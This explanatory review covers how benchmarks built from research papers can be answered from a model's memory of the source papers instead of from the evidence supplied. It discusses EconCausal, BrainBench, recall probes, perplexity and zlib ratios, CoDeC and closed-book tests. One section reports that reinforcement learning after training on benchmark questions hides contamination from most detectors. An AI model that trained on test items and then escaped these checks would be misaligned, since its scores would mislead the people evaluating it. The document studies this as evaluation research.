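# Document memorisation and evidence-based reasoning in benchmarks built from research papers

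## How a benchmark is made from published papers, and where memory can enter

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, which researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Many benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, take their questions from published research papers. Papers suit this purpose because experts have reviewed them and each one ties a claim to data and a method. But developers train language models on very large collections of text, which often include the papers, along with lecture notes and news articles about them. A model that answers correctly may therefore have remembered the answer rather than worked it out from the evidence provided.

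The source paper is the published study that a question and its correct answer are taken from. An item is one question, the material given to the model with it, and the answer scored as correct. Document recall means answering from what the model retained about the source paper from training, whether or not it can name or quote the paper. Grounded reasoning means reaching an answer from the evidence supplied with the question, so that the answer changes when relevant evidence changes. A model can do both on the same item, and the score alone does not show how much it relied on each.

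### From a paper to an item

Builders of these benchmarks select papers, extract a claim from each, write a question about it, set the correct answer, and decide what the model will see. Memory can enter at any of these steps. Papers in prestigious journals supply better evidence, but other people also write about them more. A precise question is easier to answer fairly, but its details can identify the study.

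The last decision, what the model sees, divides the field into two kinds of test. In one kind, the model receives the paper and answers questions about it. An early example, QASPER (Dasigi et al., 2021), has 5,049 questions about natural language processing papers, and human annotators marked the passages that support each answer. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) extended the design to 494 papers in eight fields. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote its 6,211 questions, along with expected answers and supporting passages. Some questions need a single passage, some need passages from distant sections, and others rest on a false premise, such as a question about the placebo arm of a study that had only one arm.

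In the other kind of test, the model receives a description of a study without its findings and has to predict them. Some tests fall in between. *PaperMind* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave models a figure or table from a paper, along with that paper's introduction, and asked for a caption or a paragraph of analysis. It used the original caption or paragraph as the correct answer, so a model that had memorised the text would already have the answer.

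Recall plays a different part in each kind. When the model has the paper, the answer is in the text, but the model may recall it instead of reading it. A closed-book test, which repeats the question without the paper or any search tools, can show how much the model can answer from memory. When the findings are missing, the model has to predict them unless it has seen them elsewhere and remembers them.

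Even a test that supplies the paper can give high marks to answers whose support is doubtful. On a sample of 100 ResearchQA questions, eight models averaged between 4.7 and 5.0 out of 5 for factual accuracy, but a matching program found only 70 to 85 percent of their quotations in the text of the papers. Errors in extracting text from PDF files may explain part of the shortfall. The shortfall matters because only a verifiable quotation ties a correct answer to the paper.

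### EconCausal

*EconCausal* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) is a large test that withholds findings. Its questions are about cause and effect in economics and finance, such as which way an outcome moves when a government raises a subsidy or a firm changes its policy. The benchmark has been revised several times, and where versions differ, the figures here come from the October 2026 version.

They began with working papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, issued between 1991 and 2025. They kept the 5,006 that later appeared in five leading economics journals or three leading finance journals. Four stages turned these into data:

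1. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, read each paper three times and listed its causal claims. Each claim has a treatment (the thing that changes), an outcome (the thing it affects) and a sign (the direction of the effect). The pipeline kept treatment–outcome pairs that turned up in at least two of the three readings and settled the sign by majority vote.
2. A model classified each paper as empirical or theoretical, noted its statistical methods, and wrote a context of at most 100 words giving the time, place, population and background.
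3. For empirical papers only, a model checked whether that context fitted each separate claim and edited it where it did not.
4. Three models from different developers scored every claim from 0 to 3 on six criteria. One criterion was that the context should not give away the sign. Claims with an average below 2 on any criterion, or a total below 15, dropped out. This removed 27.3 percent of the candidates.

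This left 10,490 triplets of treatment, outcome and sign, each with its context, from 2,595 papers. Three economists, two of whom were benchmark authors, rated a sample of 206 triplets and approved 86.6 percent of those that had passed the filter. The sign was rarely the problem, since 97.6 percent of the sample scored at least 2 out of 3 for it.

The correct answer to every item is one of four labels. "+" and "−" mean a statistically significant increase and decrease, respectively. "None" means no significant effect, and "Mixed" means the effect differs between groups or equally central results point in opposite directions. Each label is based on the result that the paper's authors preferred.

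Lee and colleagues built three tasks from this material and tested 19 models on them. Of these, 12 were closed (available only through the developer's service) and 7 were open (with weights that anyone can download).

| Task | What the model receives | Questions | Best score | Closed average | Open average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, economics | Context, treatment, outcome | 947 | 83.9% | 73.4% | 61.3% |
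| 1, finance | Context, treatment, outcome | 860 | 83.1% | 72.9% | 58.2% |
| 2 | The same, plus a related finding from another paper | 415 | 90.6% | 77.9% | 69.4% |
| 3 | As in Task 2, with the related finding's sign falsified | 1,245 | 87.7% | 63.7% | 50.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the best score on the economics half of Task 1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led everywhere else. In an earlier version of the paper, the top models scored 88 percent on questions with a fixed context, and that figure still circulates. Accuracy also differed sharply between labels, which the averages don't show. On the economics items of Task 1, the 19 models identified 80 percent of the "+" cases but only 18 percent of the "None" cases.

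### The minimum-wage item

A single answer can be hard to interpret, as one of the sample questions that Lee and colleagues print for Task 1 shows. The treatment is a rise in the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05, and the outcome is employment. The context mentions eastern Pennsylvania, a comparison of establishments in February–March and November–December 1992, and a regional recession at the time, but it doesn't give the result.

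For an economist, that description fits one famous study, Card and Krueger's *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1993). They surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage on April 1, 1992. Pennsylvania kept its minimum at $4.25, so they used restaurants there to estimate what would have happened without the increase. They found that New Jersey restaurants increased employment by 13 percent relative to those in Pennsylvania, contrary to the standard prediction that a higher minimum wage would reduce employment. The *American Economic Review* published the study the next year (Card and Krueger, 1994), and the abstract of that version includes both wage levels and the phrase "eastern Pennsylvania".

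The finding suggests that the correct label is "+". A cautious reading of the estimates could lead to "None" instead, because the label "+" is only for significant effects. The textbook answer, "−", would be wrong on either reading.

So a model that answers "+" may be recalling Card and Krueger, while one that answers "−" may have followed the reasoning taught in introductory courses, because the context offers little reason to depart from the usual prediction. Reasoning can also lead to "+". Where a few employers have the power to set wages, a condition economists call monopsony, a higher minimum wage can draw more people into work without making it unprofitable to hire them. But the item contains no evidence about that power, so a model that chooses the monopsony argument over the standard one may be doing so because it recalls the published result.

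The study's result was later disputed. *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment* compared the original telephone survey with payroll records from 230 restaurants and found much larger swings in employment in the survey. The Wall Street Journal's *‘Natural experiments’ lead to an economics Nobel* (2021) recounts that David Neumark and William Wascher, using payroll data, concluded that employment in New Jersey had fallen relative to Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger (1998), in *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase*, replied that the combined payroll sample showed no difference in the growth of hours once they allowed for how often firms reported. A model that had learned this exchange might sensibly answer "None", or even "−", but the benchmark's key records only what one paper reported.

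### Five sources of a correct answer

A model can correctly answer a question written from a published paper by recalling the question, recalling the paper, using domain knowledge, taking a shortcut, or reasoning from the evidence.

Memory enters most plainly when a model recalls the question itself. Lee and colleagues have put their dataset online, so later models may train on the items together with their labels. This is one form of contamination, which occurs when training data include a benchmark's questions and answers or the documents that contain the answers. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from a milder form, in which the model has seen many training examples of the same task but not the test questions. They suggest that a model that has seen 10,000 school mathematics problems may need only a familiar pattern to solve the next one,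 while a model that has seen three might have to work it out.

Document recall can occur without exposure to the benchmark, because a model can learn the content from the source paper or an account of it. For example, a 2025 class quiz from MIT OpenCourseWare includes a question about what economists believed when Card and Krueger's paper appeared, and newspapers have retold the result for decades. Document recall is also broader than memorisation, which Nwadike and colleagues define as the near-exact reproduction of a sequence of text. A model could recall that New Jersey employment rose without being able to recite a line of the article. Researchers can look for document recall with a recall probe, a separate test of whether the model can name, summarise or recite the source paper. Lee and colleagues ran one on 68 items. They also ran tests with papers released after August 2025, hoping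 that these fell beyond most models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates after which developers report no training data.

Domain knowledge is general knowledge of a field, learned from many sources rather than from one source paper. Someone who has never heard of Card and Krueger may still know that studies of small minimum-wage increases often find little job loss. Domain knowledge is hard to distinguish from document recall for a study this famous, because its result is now widely taught in the field. The two are easier to tell apart for an obscure finding in corporate finance.

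Models can also use shortcuts, which are cues such as wording or answer frequency that give the right answer without the intended reasoning. For example, Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the EconCausal study, had an accuracy of 57.0 percent on the economics items, but it almost certainly answered "+" to nearly all of them. The evidence is in its macro-F1, which Lee and colleagues also report and which scores each of the four labels separately and averages them. If a share *p* of the items have the label "+", a model that always answers "+" has an accuracy of *p*. It scores 2*p*/(1 + *p*) on that label and zero on the other three, so its macro-F1 is *p*/(2(1 + *p*)). With *p* = 0.570 the formula gives 0.18, and Llama's macro-F1 was 0.183.

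As a check on shortcuts, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in each item. It scored 46.5 percent in economics and 47.3 percent in finance, while the language models averaged 69.0 and 67.5 percent. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the classifier, which they tuned on macro-F1, did worse than always answering "+" would have done. In Task 2, the related finding has the same sign as the target in 291 of the 415 pairs, so the shortcut of copying its sign would score 70.1 percent, slightly more than the open models averaged.

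That leaves grounded reasoning, which a high score is usually supposed to show. When a test supplies the paper, grounded reasoning means finding the relevant passages and drawing the right conclusion from them. It is harder to define when a test withholds the findings, because a 100-word context contains no data. The model has to combine the details it receives, such as a recession or a particular group of workers, with what it knows about economics. Lee and colleagues therefore also withheld the context or altered the sign of the related finding to see whether the answers changed.

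Whether domain knowledge counts as a fault therefore depends on what the test is meant to measure. Task 1 of EconCausal explicitly tests whether models have absorbed the causal findings of good economic research, so it should detect domain knowledge. Tasks 2 and 3 are meant to show whether a model adjusts to a new setting and resists a false report, but a model can use general knowledge to get the right sign while ignoring the evidence. The confound is even stronger when a test supplies the paper. A reader who knows clinical trials expects a placebo group, and that expectation leads to the wrong answer on ResearchQA's question about the single-arm study.

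A small human comparison shows how hard these sources are to separate. Lee and colleagues gave three economists ten Task 1 questions each. The economists scored 35.6 percent on the economics questions, while the closed models averaged 55.8 percent on the same questions. The models may remember more of the papers, know more economics, or follow the frequency of the labels more closely. The economists gave thirty answers in all, half of them correct, which is too few to tell these explanations apart.

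## Testing whether a model remembers the source paper

A recall probe is the most direct way to find out whether a model knows a source paper. Researchers can also count the word sequences the model's writing shares with the paper, or examine the probabilities the model assigns to a text. Each method detects only some kinds of memory.

### Naming the paper from the item

To test recall, Lee and colleagues grouped the Task 1 items of EconCausal by field and the year the working paper came out, then drew one item from each group. This gave 68 items from 68 papers, half in economics and half in finance. They gave all 19 models the context, treatment and outcome, without search tools, and asked them to identify the study. An answer counted as full recall only if it gave the right title, at least one right author and the right journal. The researchers accepted small variations in the title, counted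 "unknown" as a failure and checked doubtful matches by hand.

On average, the closed models recalled all three details for 22.7 percent of the items, and the open models did so for 0.6 percent. The results for eight of the models show how much individual models differed from these averages.

| Model | All three | Journal | An author | Title | Correlation with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
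| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.9% | 77.9% | 86.8% | 82.4% | 0.012 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.8% | 67.6% | 82.4% | 64.7% | −0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.1% | 63.2% | 72.1% | 55.9% | 0.075 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.5% | 42.6% | 58.8% | 32.4% | −0.084 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.7% | 22.1% | 25.0% | 19.1% | 0.144 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.4% | 19.1% | 25.0% | 11.8% | −0.098 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 10.3% | 0.134 |
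| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 19.1% | 5.9% | 7.4% | undefined |

Three Gemini models account for two thirds of the recall among the closed models, and the other nine average just under 10 percent recall. Llama 3.3 70B was the only open model that fully identified any paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified more than three quarters of the papers from descriptions of at most 100 words that contained no names or findings. This is one reason some benchmark builders mask identifying details.

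Requiring all three details reduces the chance of counting a lucky guess as memory. The benchmark draws on only eight journals, so a model can sometimes guess the right one. Qwen3 32B named the right journal for 19 percent of the items but never got all three details right. However, the rule also excludes partial memories. Claude Opus 4.6 named an author for 59 percent of the items and all three details for 27 percent. It may have guessed some of the authors from the topic, since economists often work on one subject for years, but it probably remembered others without recalling the remaining details.

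Lee and colleagues then tested whether each model did better on the items whose papers it recalled. For the 13 models that recalled any paper, the correlation between recall and a correct answer ranged from −0.124 to 0.144, and none of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. An earlier version of the paper did not test recall. Its evidence against memorisation was that accuracy stayed flat across publication years, which is weaker because models could have read papers from all of those years.

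### How much recall could still contribute

The lack of a correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the sample has only 68 items. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled 53 of the papers and failed to recall 15. If its accuracy in both groups is close to the 83.8 percent it scored on the economics items, the difference between the groups has a 95 percent margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Its correlation of 0.012 corresponds to a difference of about one point. The data therefore fit best with little or no gain from recall, but they do not rule out a gain of as much as 20 points.

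A simple formula shows what this uncertainty means for the benchmark score:

A = m·a + (1 − m)·b

Here A is the accuracy over all items, m is the share of items whose source paper the model recalls, a is the accuracy on those items, and b is the accuracy on the rest. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, A is 0.838 and m is 0.779. These figures come from different samples (947 economics items for A, 68 items from both fields for m), so the result is only an illustration.

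If recalling the paper always yields the right answer, then a = 1 and b = (0.838 − 0.779) / 0.221, or about 27 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from random guessing among four labels. If recall does not help, a and b are equal, and the model scores about 84 percent on the papers it does not recall. Both cases give the same overall score, so we cannot tell from it alone which is closer to the truth.

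Other evidence makes the first case unlikely. A model that answered "+" to every economics item would score 57 percent, so a capable model should do much better than 27 percent on unfamiliar papers. A 73-point gap between recalled and unrecalled papers would also have been clear even in 68 items, but a 20-point gap might not have been. With a 20-point gap, accuracy would be about 88 percent on recalled papers and 68 percent on the others, and recall would account for roughly 16 points of the total score.

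The comparison may also understate the effect of memory. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a model that fails to identify a source may still have some implicit recall of its findings. Such papers count as "unrecalled" and raise that group's accuracy, which narrows the gap. Differences in difficulty could also hide an effect. Studies such as Card and Krueger's are famous partly because they contradicted the standard prediction. If the papers a model can name tend to have surprising answers, recall may only offset their difficulty.

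Lee and colleagues also tested for memorisation indirectly, using citation counts. A much-cited paper appears in more of the text that models train on, so models that rely on recall should do better on items based on it. They took the counts from OpenAlex, a public index of research papers, and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a correct answer. The regression covered 34,276 answers from 19 models on 1,804 items, and controlled for year, model, correct label and journal.

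The coefficient was 0.000256 per citation, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.000443 to 0.000955. These numbers are small because they describe the effect of a single citation. For 1,000 extra citations, the estimate multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.29, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.60. At the upper end, a model that answers 70 percent of items correctly would answer 86 percent correctly for papers with 1,000 more citations. The regression therefore found no significant link, but it does not rule out a large one. It also uses raw citation counts, so a few papers with very high counts may strongly influence the estimate.

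### Summarising the paper from its title

Asking a model to summarise a paper from its title is more direct than prompting it with an anonymous description, and the summary can reveal knowledge of the content even if the model cannot name the journal. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) used this kind of probe to decide which papers to keep in its test.

Wen and colleagues' test measures how much help a model needs to arrive at the main idea of a recent deep-learning paper. The model asks multiple-choice questions and gives each possible answer a probability. A second model, which has a summary of the paper, picks the answer. If the first model gave that answer a probability of *p*, the answer counts as −log₂ *p* bits of help, so an answer it thought had a one-in-eight chance counts as three bits. They proved that if the expected total is *K* bits, the model would reach the idea without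 help with a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ. The best single model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits under the stricter of two standards for a match. A model that remembered the paper could give the right answers high probabilities and so get a low total, which could be mistaken for inventiveness.

To screen for memorisation, Wen and colleagues gave models only each paper's title and asked for its research problem, method, technical approach and findings. They cut titles at the first colon, since subtitles often describe the method. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, compared each answer with a private summary of the paper and scored their agreement in meaning from 0 to 100.

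They first ran the probe with Claude Opus 5 on 849 papers that had topped a daily list on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and papers, between May 2023 and August 2026. The average score stayed high through November 2025, when it was 87.9, then fell to 52.6 in December. Because of this drop, they set the threshold at 80 and removed every paper on which any audited model scored 80 or higher. That left 40 papers for development and 87 for the test.

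On those 87 papers, the average scores were 27.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 23.4 for Fable 5, 22.7 for Opus 5, 13.4 for GLM-5.3 and 1.5 for GPT-6 Astra. The audit covered Fable 5, although the test was run on the later Fable 5.1.

The sharp fall in the scores is good evidence that the probe responds to memory, because the titles are unlikely to have become much less informative within a month. The threshold is less reliable, because a paper with a score of 79 stays in the test even though the model may have memorised most of its content. A model with relevant knowledge can also guess part of a paper from its title, so an average in the twenties may involve no recall. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and the others may partly reflect how readily each model guesses when it cannot recall a paper. Running the probe on invented titles would show how many points a model can earn by guessing alone.

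Wen and colleagues also checked whether the guidance models needed varied with a paper's date. If traces of memory remained, the models should have needed less guidance on the earliest test papers than on the latest. For three of the models combined, the amount of guidance they needed had no significant correlation with a paper's date, although the dates span only about four months.

### Reciting text and references

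A stricter test is whether the model can reproduce the paper's words. In *AGENTIDEABENCH*, Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well models propose new research hypotheses in narrow subfields of five sciences. They worried that newer models might do better because they had memorised the papers behind each subfield. Most of those papers came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and scores did not depend on how long after the cutoff a paper appeared.

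Mo and colleagues also asked 21 models to recite each paper's background section and reference list. They measured the overlap with the original text using ROUGE-L, which scores two texts from 0 to 1 based on the longest series of words they share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The average score was 0.014 for the background and 0.060 for the references. Models reported the paper as unknown in 91 percent of cases for the background and 79 percent for the references. The oldest model, Mistral 7B, scored up to 0.17 on references, which Mo and colleagues attribute to made-up answers.

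These figures make it unlikely that the models memorised the target papers verbatim, but they are weaker evidence about whether the models remember the content. An answer of "unknown" shares hardly any words with the true text, so the low averages mostly reflect how often models declined to answer. A model could also know a paper's main result and score close to zero, because ROUGE-L gives credit only for matching words.

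Mo and colleagues also report that models that could reproduce more of the target papers had slightly lower benchmark scores, with a correlation of −0.32, and conclude that memorisation gives no measurable advantage. With 21 models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.66 to 0.13, so the true correlation could easily be zero. The comparison also mixes old and new models. An old model that invents plausible references will appear to remember more and will write weaker hypotheses for unrelated reasons. Unlike Wen and colleagues, Mo and colleagues used the probe to argue against memorisation in general and set no threshold for excluding individual papers.

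Mo and colleagues found that memorisation can also affect the models that score the answers. When they rewrote famous papers as hypotheses and submitted them to an early version of their scoring system, the papers averaged 4.78 out of 10, below the 5.20 average for ideas written by models. The critic models recognised the famous ideas and marked them down as already known, but gave credit for originality to fluent combinations of existing work that they did not recognise. The revised system retrieves earlier literature and requires the critics to use it to justify their originality scores. Under this system, seven ideas from award-winning papers averaged 7.71, and the best model averaged 6.33.

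### Counting shared word sequences

Researchers can also look for copied text without asking the model to recite anything. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied how often language models use "rather than" in scientific writing. Three OpenAI models wrote full papers from the titles and abstracts of 400 real ones, half from 2019 and half from 2026. The models had probably trained on many of the 2019 papers, so some of their phrases could have come from the originals.

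The check counts the 8-word and 13-word sequences in a generated paper that also appear in the body of the source paper. Zamaraeva and colleagues excluded any sequence that also appears in the abstract, since the model had received it. For a baseline, they repeated the count against a different paper from the same collection, because any two papers in one field share some stock phrases by chance.

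The generated papers shared almost no 13-word runs with their sources, and none with the unrelated papers. The longest matches were entries from standard reference lists, the titles given to the models, and one widely reported table of dataset statistics. GPT-4o had slightly more overlap than the other two models, probably because it copied parts of the abstract, and the source's PDF text broke the same words across lines differently. The results were similar for 2019 and 2026 papers, although the models could hardly have trained on most of the 2026 papers.

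The unrelated paper makes this design more convincing than an overlap score alone, but some matches still need a closer look. A famous reference appears in thousands of papers, so a model can reproduce it without remembering the paper being tested. The method also detects only copied wording, so it would count no matches if a generated paper reported its source's results in new words. The models had no instruction to reproduce the originals, so the method may miss passages they could recite if asked. For EconCausal, where the answer is a single sign, a memory too vague to produce matching words could still be enough to answer correctly.

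### Perplexity and the zlib ratio

All of these probes depend on what the model writes. Language models also assign a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word), and text that a model has memorised should surprise it less. Perplexity measures this surprise. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it:

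perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 to four successive tokens, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perplexity of 1 would mean that it predicted every token with certainty.

Low perplexity does not prove memorisation, because some texts are easy to predict. A page that repeats one sentence has low perplexity even if the model was not trained on it. The zlib-perplexity ratio is meant to correct for this. Zlib is a compression program that shortens files mainly by finding repetition, and it is not trained on other texts. The researcher divides the passage's compressed size by the model's perplexity on the passage. A repetitive page compresses well, which keeps the ratio down. A passage that zlib cannot shorten much but the model predicts easily has a high ratio, which is a sign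 of possible memorisation.

The correction is incomplete because a language model captures far more of the regularities of language than zlib does. Wen and colleagues compressed their summaries of the 87 test papers with gzip, which uses the same compression method as zlib, and needed a median of 5,712 bits. The open model GLM 5.3 needed 1,147 bits, calculated from its perplexity and the number of tokens. Claude Opus 5 had written the summaries for the experiment, so GLM 5.3 could not have memorised their wording. A fivefold advantage can therefore come from general knowledge of language and the field. To interpret a ratio, researchers need to compare it with ratios for similar texts, some that were certainly in the model's training data and some that were not.

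### BrainBench

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) presents BrainBench, an influential benchmark that tests whether models can predict experimental findings. Each item pairs an abstract published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 with a version in which neuroscientists substantially changed the results but kept the text coherent. The task is to pick the original.

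The human participants read both versions and chose one. For the models, Luo and colleagues computed the perplexity of each version and counted the less surprising one as the model's choice. Fifteen models averaged 81.4 percent on the 200 pairs, and the 171 human experts who passed the attention and expertise checks averaged 63.4 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. Keeping just the 20 percent of human answers with the highest self-reported expertise on each item raised the human average only to 66.2 percent. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones, and models tuned for conversation did worse than their base models.

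The human experts and the models found different items hard. The average correlation in item difficulty was 0.15 between a model and the experts, and 0.75 between two models. This suggests that the models choose answers in a similar way to each other and differently from the experts, but it does not show whether memory is involved.

Luo and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether the models used the whole abstract. In the first, they showed the models only the sentences that differed between the two versions, without the background and methods, and performance fell sharply. In the second, they replaced sentences with others from the same subfield of neuroscience, so that the text still sounded like neuroscience but no longer described one study. Performance again fell significantly. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models integrate information across the abstract, which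 is reasonable, but memorisation would produce the same pattern. If a model had memorised an abstract, the opening sentences would help it predict the rest, and it would lose that help if they were removed or replaced.

Memorisation would also be especially helpful on this task, because the quantity used to score the model is also a sign of memorisation. A model that had seen the original abstract would tend to assign it a higher probability than the altered one, and so would get the item right without understanding the experiment.

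Luo and colleagues compared the zlib-perplexity ratios of the BrainBench abstracts with that of the Gettysburg Address, a text that models have surely memorised. The Address showed signs of memorisation, but the abstracts did not. The models also did no better on items from early 2023, for which a preprint or other early version was more likely to have reached the training data. Luo and colleagues concluded from these checks that the items were new to the models.

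The developers of some of the models had published the training data, so Luo and colleagues could compare texts known to be in it with texts known not to be. The ratios for the two groups overlapped heavily. The researchers suggest that a model sees a scientific article so few times that it retains general patterns rather than the wording.

That finding undermines the ratio as a test for this kind of text. The method can identify a speech that appears many times in the training data, but if it gives similar values for scientific papers the model has and hasn't been trained on, a normal value for a BrainBench abstract is little evidence either way. The publication dates are better evidence that the items were new. Luo and colleagues' explanation also fits the concern about document recall, since a model that retains the gist of an article may well retain the direction of its main result.

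### CoDeC and the fragility of detectors

A newer method compares the model with itself. In their 2025 paper *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski and colleagues proposed CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take one item from a dataset and record the average log-probability that the model gives to its tokens.
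2. Put other items from the same dataset in front of it and measure the same item again.
3. Note whether the model's confidence in the item rose or fell.
4. Repeat this for the whole dataset. The CoDeC score is the share of items for which confidence fell.

The added examples usually help when the dataset is unfamiliar, because they reveal its format, vocabulary and style. A model that trained on the dataset has already learned these features, and the extra text can disrupt its recall of memorised sequences. A high score therefore suggests contamination. The paper reports that the scores clearly separate datasets the models had trained on from those they had not.

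CoDeC scores a dataset as a whole, so it cannot show which particular papers a model remembers. Language models wrote the contexts in EconCausal, so the wording of an item differs from that of its source paper. A high CoDeC score or a low perplexity on the items would suggest that a model had seen the benchmark, but a model that had read only the papers might show neither. Testing for exposure to the papers would require running the test on their own text. Both measures also need token probabilities, and Wen and colleagues point out that many of the leading closed models do not provide them. For those models, researchers have to rely on recall probes or closed-book tests.

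Training methods can also hide the traces that these detectors look for. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), Wang and colleagues deliberately trained models on benchmark questions and then tried to detect that training. They studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before they answer. Developers typically train these models first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, which has the model try problems and rewards correct answers.

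Existing detectors could find the contamination when benchmark questions entered in the first stage of training, but even a brief period of reinforcement learning afterwards removed most of the signal. Wang and colleagues traced this to a feature of the training objective that many reinforcement-learning methods share, so the effect is probably not limited to the method they used. In a second experiment, they took models that could already reason well and, as the final training step, trained them on benchmark questions with worked solutions. Most detectors then did little better than chance.

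The reported explanation is that the contaminated models also became more confident on similar questions they had never seen. Many detectors look for higher confidence on familiar items than on unfamiliar ones, and here that difference had largely disappeared. These experiments planted test questions and solutions, which should leave a stronger trace than a research paper seen once in training among billions of other documents. If detectors miss the stronger trace, a negative result for a source paper is weak evidence that a reasoning model does not remember it.

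## Withholding or altering the evidence

The methods so far look for traces of the source paper in the model. Researchers can instead remove or change the evidence in an item and compare the model's answers. If the model still answers correctly without the evidence, the answer came from something else, such as document recall, domain knowledge or luck. If they change the evidence and the answer changes accordingly, the model was using the evidence, though not necessarily well.

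### How much the evidence adds

Removing the evidence turns an item into a closed-book test. The obvious measure is the difference in accuracy with and without the evidence, but a model that already gets 90 percent right closed-book can gain only 10 points. Dividing the difference by the room for improvement gives the share of remaining errors that the evidence corrects:

G = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

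Here A_with and A_without are the accuracies with and without the evidence. G is 1 if the evidence corrects every error, 0 if it leaves accuracy unchanged, and negative if it lowers accuracy. G is a net figure, so if the evidence corrects ten answers and spoils four, G reflects only the net gain of six.

Lee and colleagues ran this comparison on 273 EconCausal items. The 19 models averaged 67.96 percent when given only the treatment and outcome, and 73.61 percent when also given the context. Adding the context therefore reduced the errors by about 18 percent (G = 0.0565 / 0.3204).

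A preference for "+" and general knowledge of economics could account for much of the 68 percent, so it is not a measure of memory. The 18 percent may reflect recall as well as reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro could name most of the source papers from such contexts, so adding one may help a model remember the paper even when the findings are withheld.

Models also rarely abstain when the context is missing. Lee and colleagues removed the context from the Task 1 items and gave GPT-4o an "Unknown" option, which it chose for 6.8 percent of the economics items and 9.4 percent of the finance items. Answering isn't unreasonable, since a treatment and an outcome often suggest a likely sign. But a confident answer is weak evidence that the model had anything specific to base it on.

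### Closed-book scores on search tests

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports the largest recent closed-book comparison for web search. It tested agents, models that can run searches and read pages over many steps, on BrowseComp and three other benchmarks, first with tools and then without any. Each model had four attempts at each question, and the question counted as correct if any attempt was right. Closed-book scores ranged from 20.4 to 62.0 percent across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, with an average of 38.9 percent.

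With tools, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar scores on BrowseComp, at 73.0 and 69.8 percent, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro depended on search far more. Tools raised its score by 49.4 points, from 20.4 percent, and raised MiniMax M2.5's by 28.5 points, from 44.5 percent.

The researchers also let the agents search a fixed library from which they had removed every document that supported the answer, leaving only irrelevant or misleading ones. Six models scored an average of 26.1 percent closed-book and 6.2 percent with this library. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5 to 8.0 percent. The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already believe. The logs support this, since more than half of the queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning. When a search did return supporting evidence, the four models they checked used it within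 the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

The fall to 6.2 percent is harder to interpret. An agent that only repeated its memory would have scored the same with the stripped library as with no library. These agents abandoned answers they could otherwise give, so the retrieved text did influence them and lowered their score. But in a test of whether answers are based on evidence, dropping an answer that no document supports might count as good behaviour.

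The researchers then wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Every model they tested scored below 2 percent on these questions without search, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. Human searchers needed about the same effort on both sets, which makes it less likely that the new questions are simply harder.

A closed-book score also includes lucky guesses. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) presents a benchmark of 2,250 questions about 800 PDF documents, such as financial filings and government reports. The researchers gave six models the test questions without the documents and told them to always guess. The models scored 11.2 percent on average, ranging from 9.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 15.2 percent for GPT-5.

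The researchers sorted the correct answers by type of question to separate luck from memory. Yes/no questions and questions that name two options can be guessed correctly half the time. The rest ask for a name, date or figure, which is hard to guess. Correct answers to these made up 5.1 percent of the test, and the researchers treat them as memorised. They also estimate that lucky guesses made up 3.0 percent of the test, which leaves about 8 percent for memory of all kinds.

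The higher estimate is doubtful because the published figures set the allowance for luck at half of each model's *correct* answers to two-option questions. It should be half of all the two-option questions the model has to guess. A model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest gets (1 + *k*)/2 of the questions right, including (1 − *k*)/2 by luck. Luck therefore accounts for half of its correct answers only if *k* is one third. If a model knows nothing, all of its correct answers are lucky, but this method would credit half of them to memory. The 5.1 percent estimate is safer, although it may also include some good guesses.

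### Closed-book scores on tests made from papers

Neither of those benchmarks comes from research papers, and the method does not suit some paper-based tests. QASPER's annotators, for example, wrote questions for someone who had the paper at hand. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested models on QASPER with several papers in the prompt, and had to rewrite questions such as "What evaluation metrics were used?" because they could refer to any of the papers. With no paper in the prompt, such a question has no definite answer, so a low closed-book score would not show that the model had not memorised the paper.

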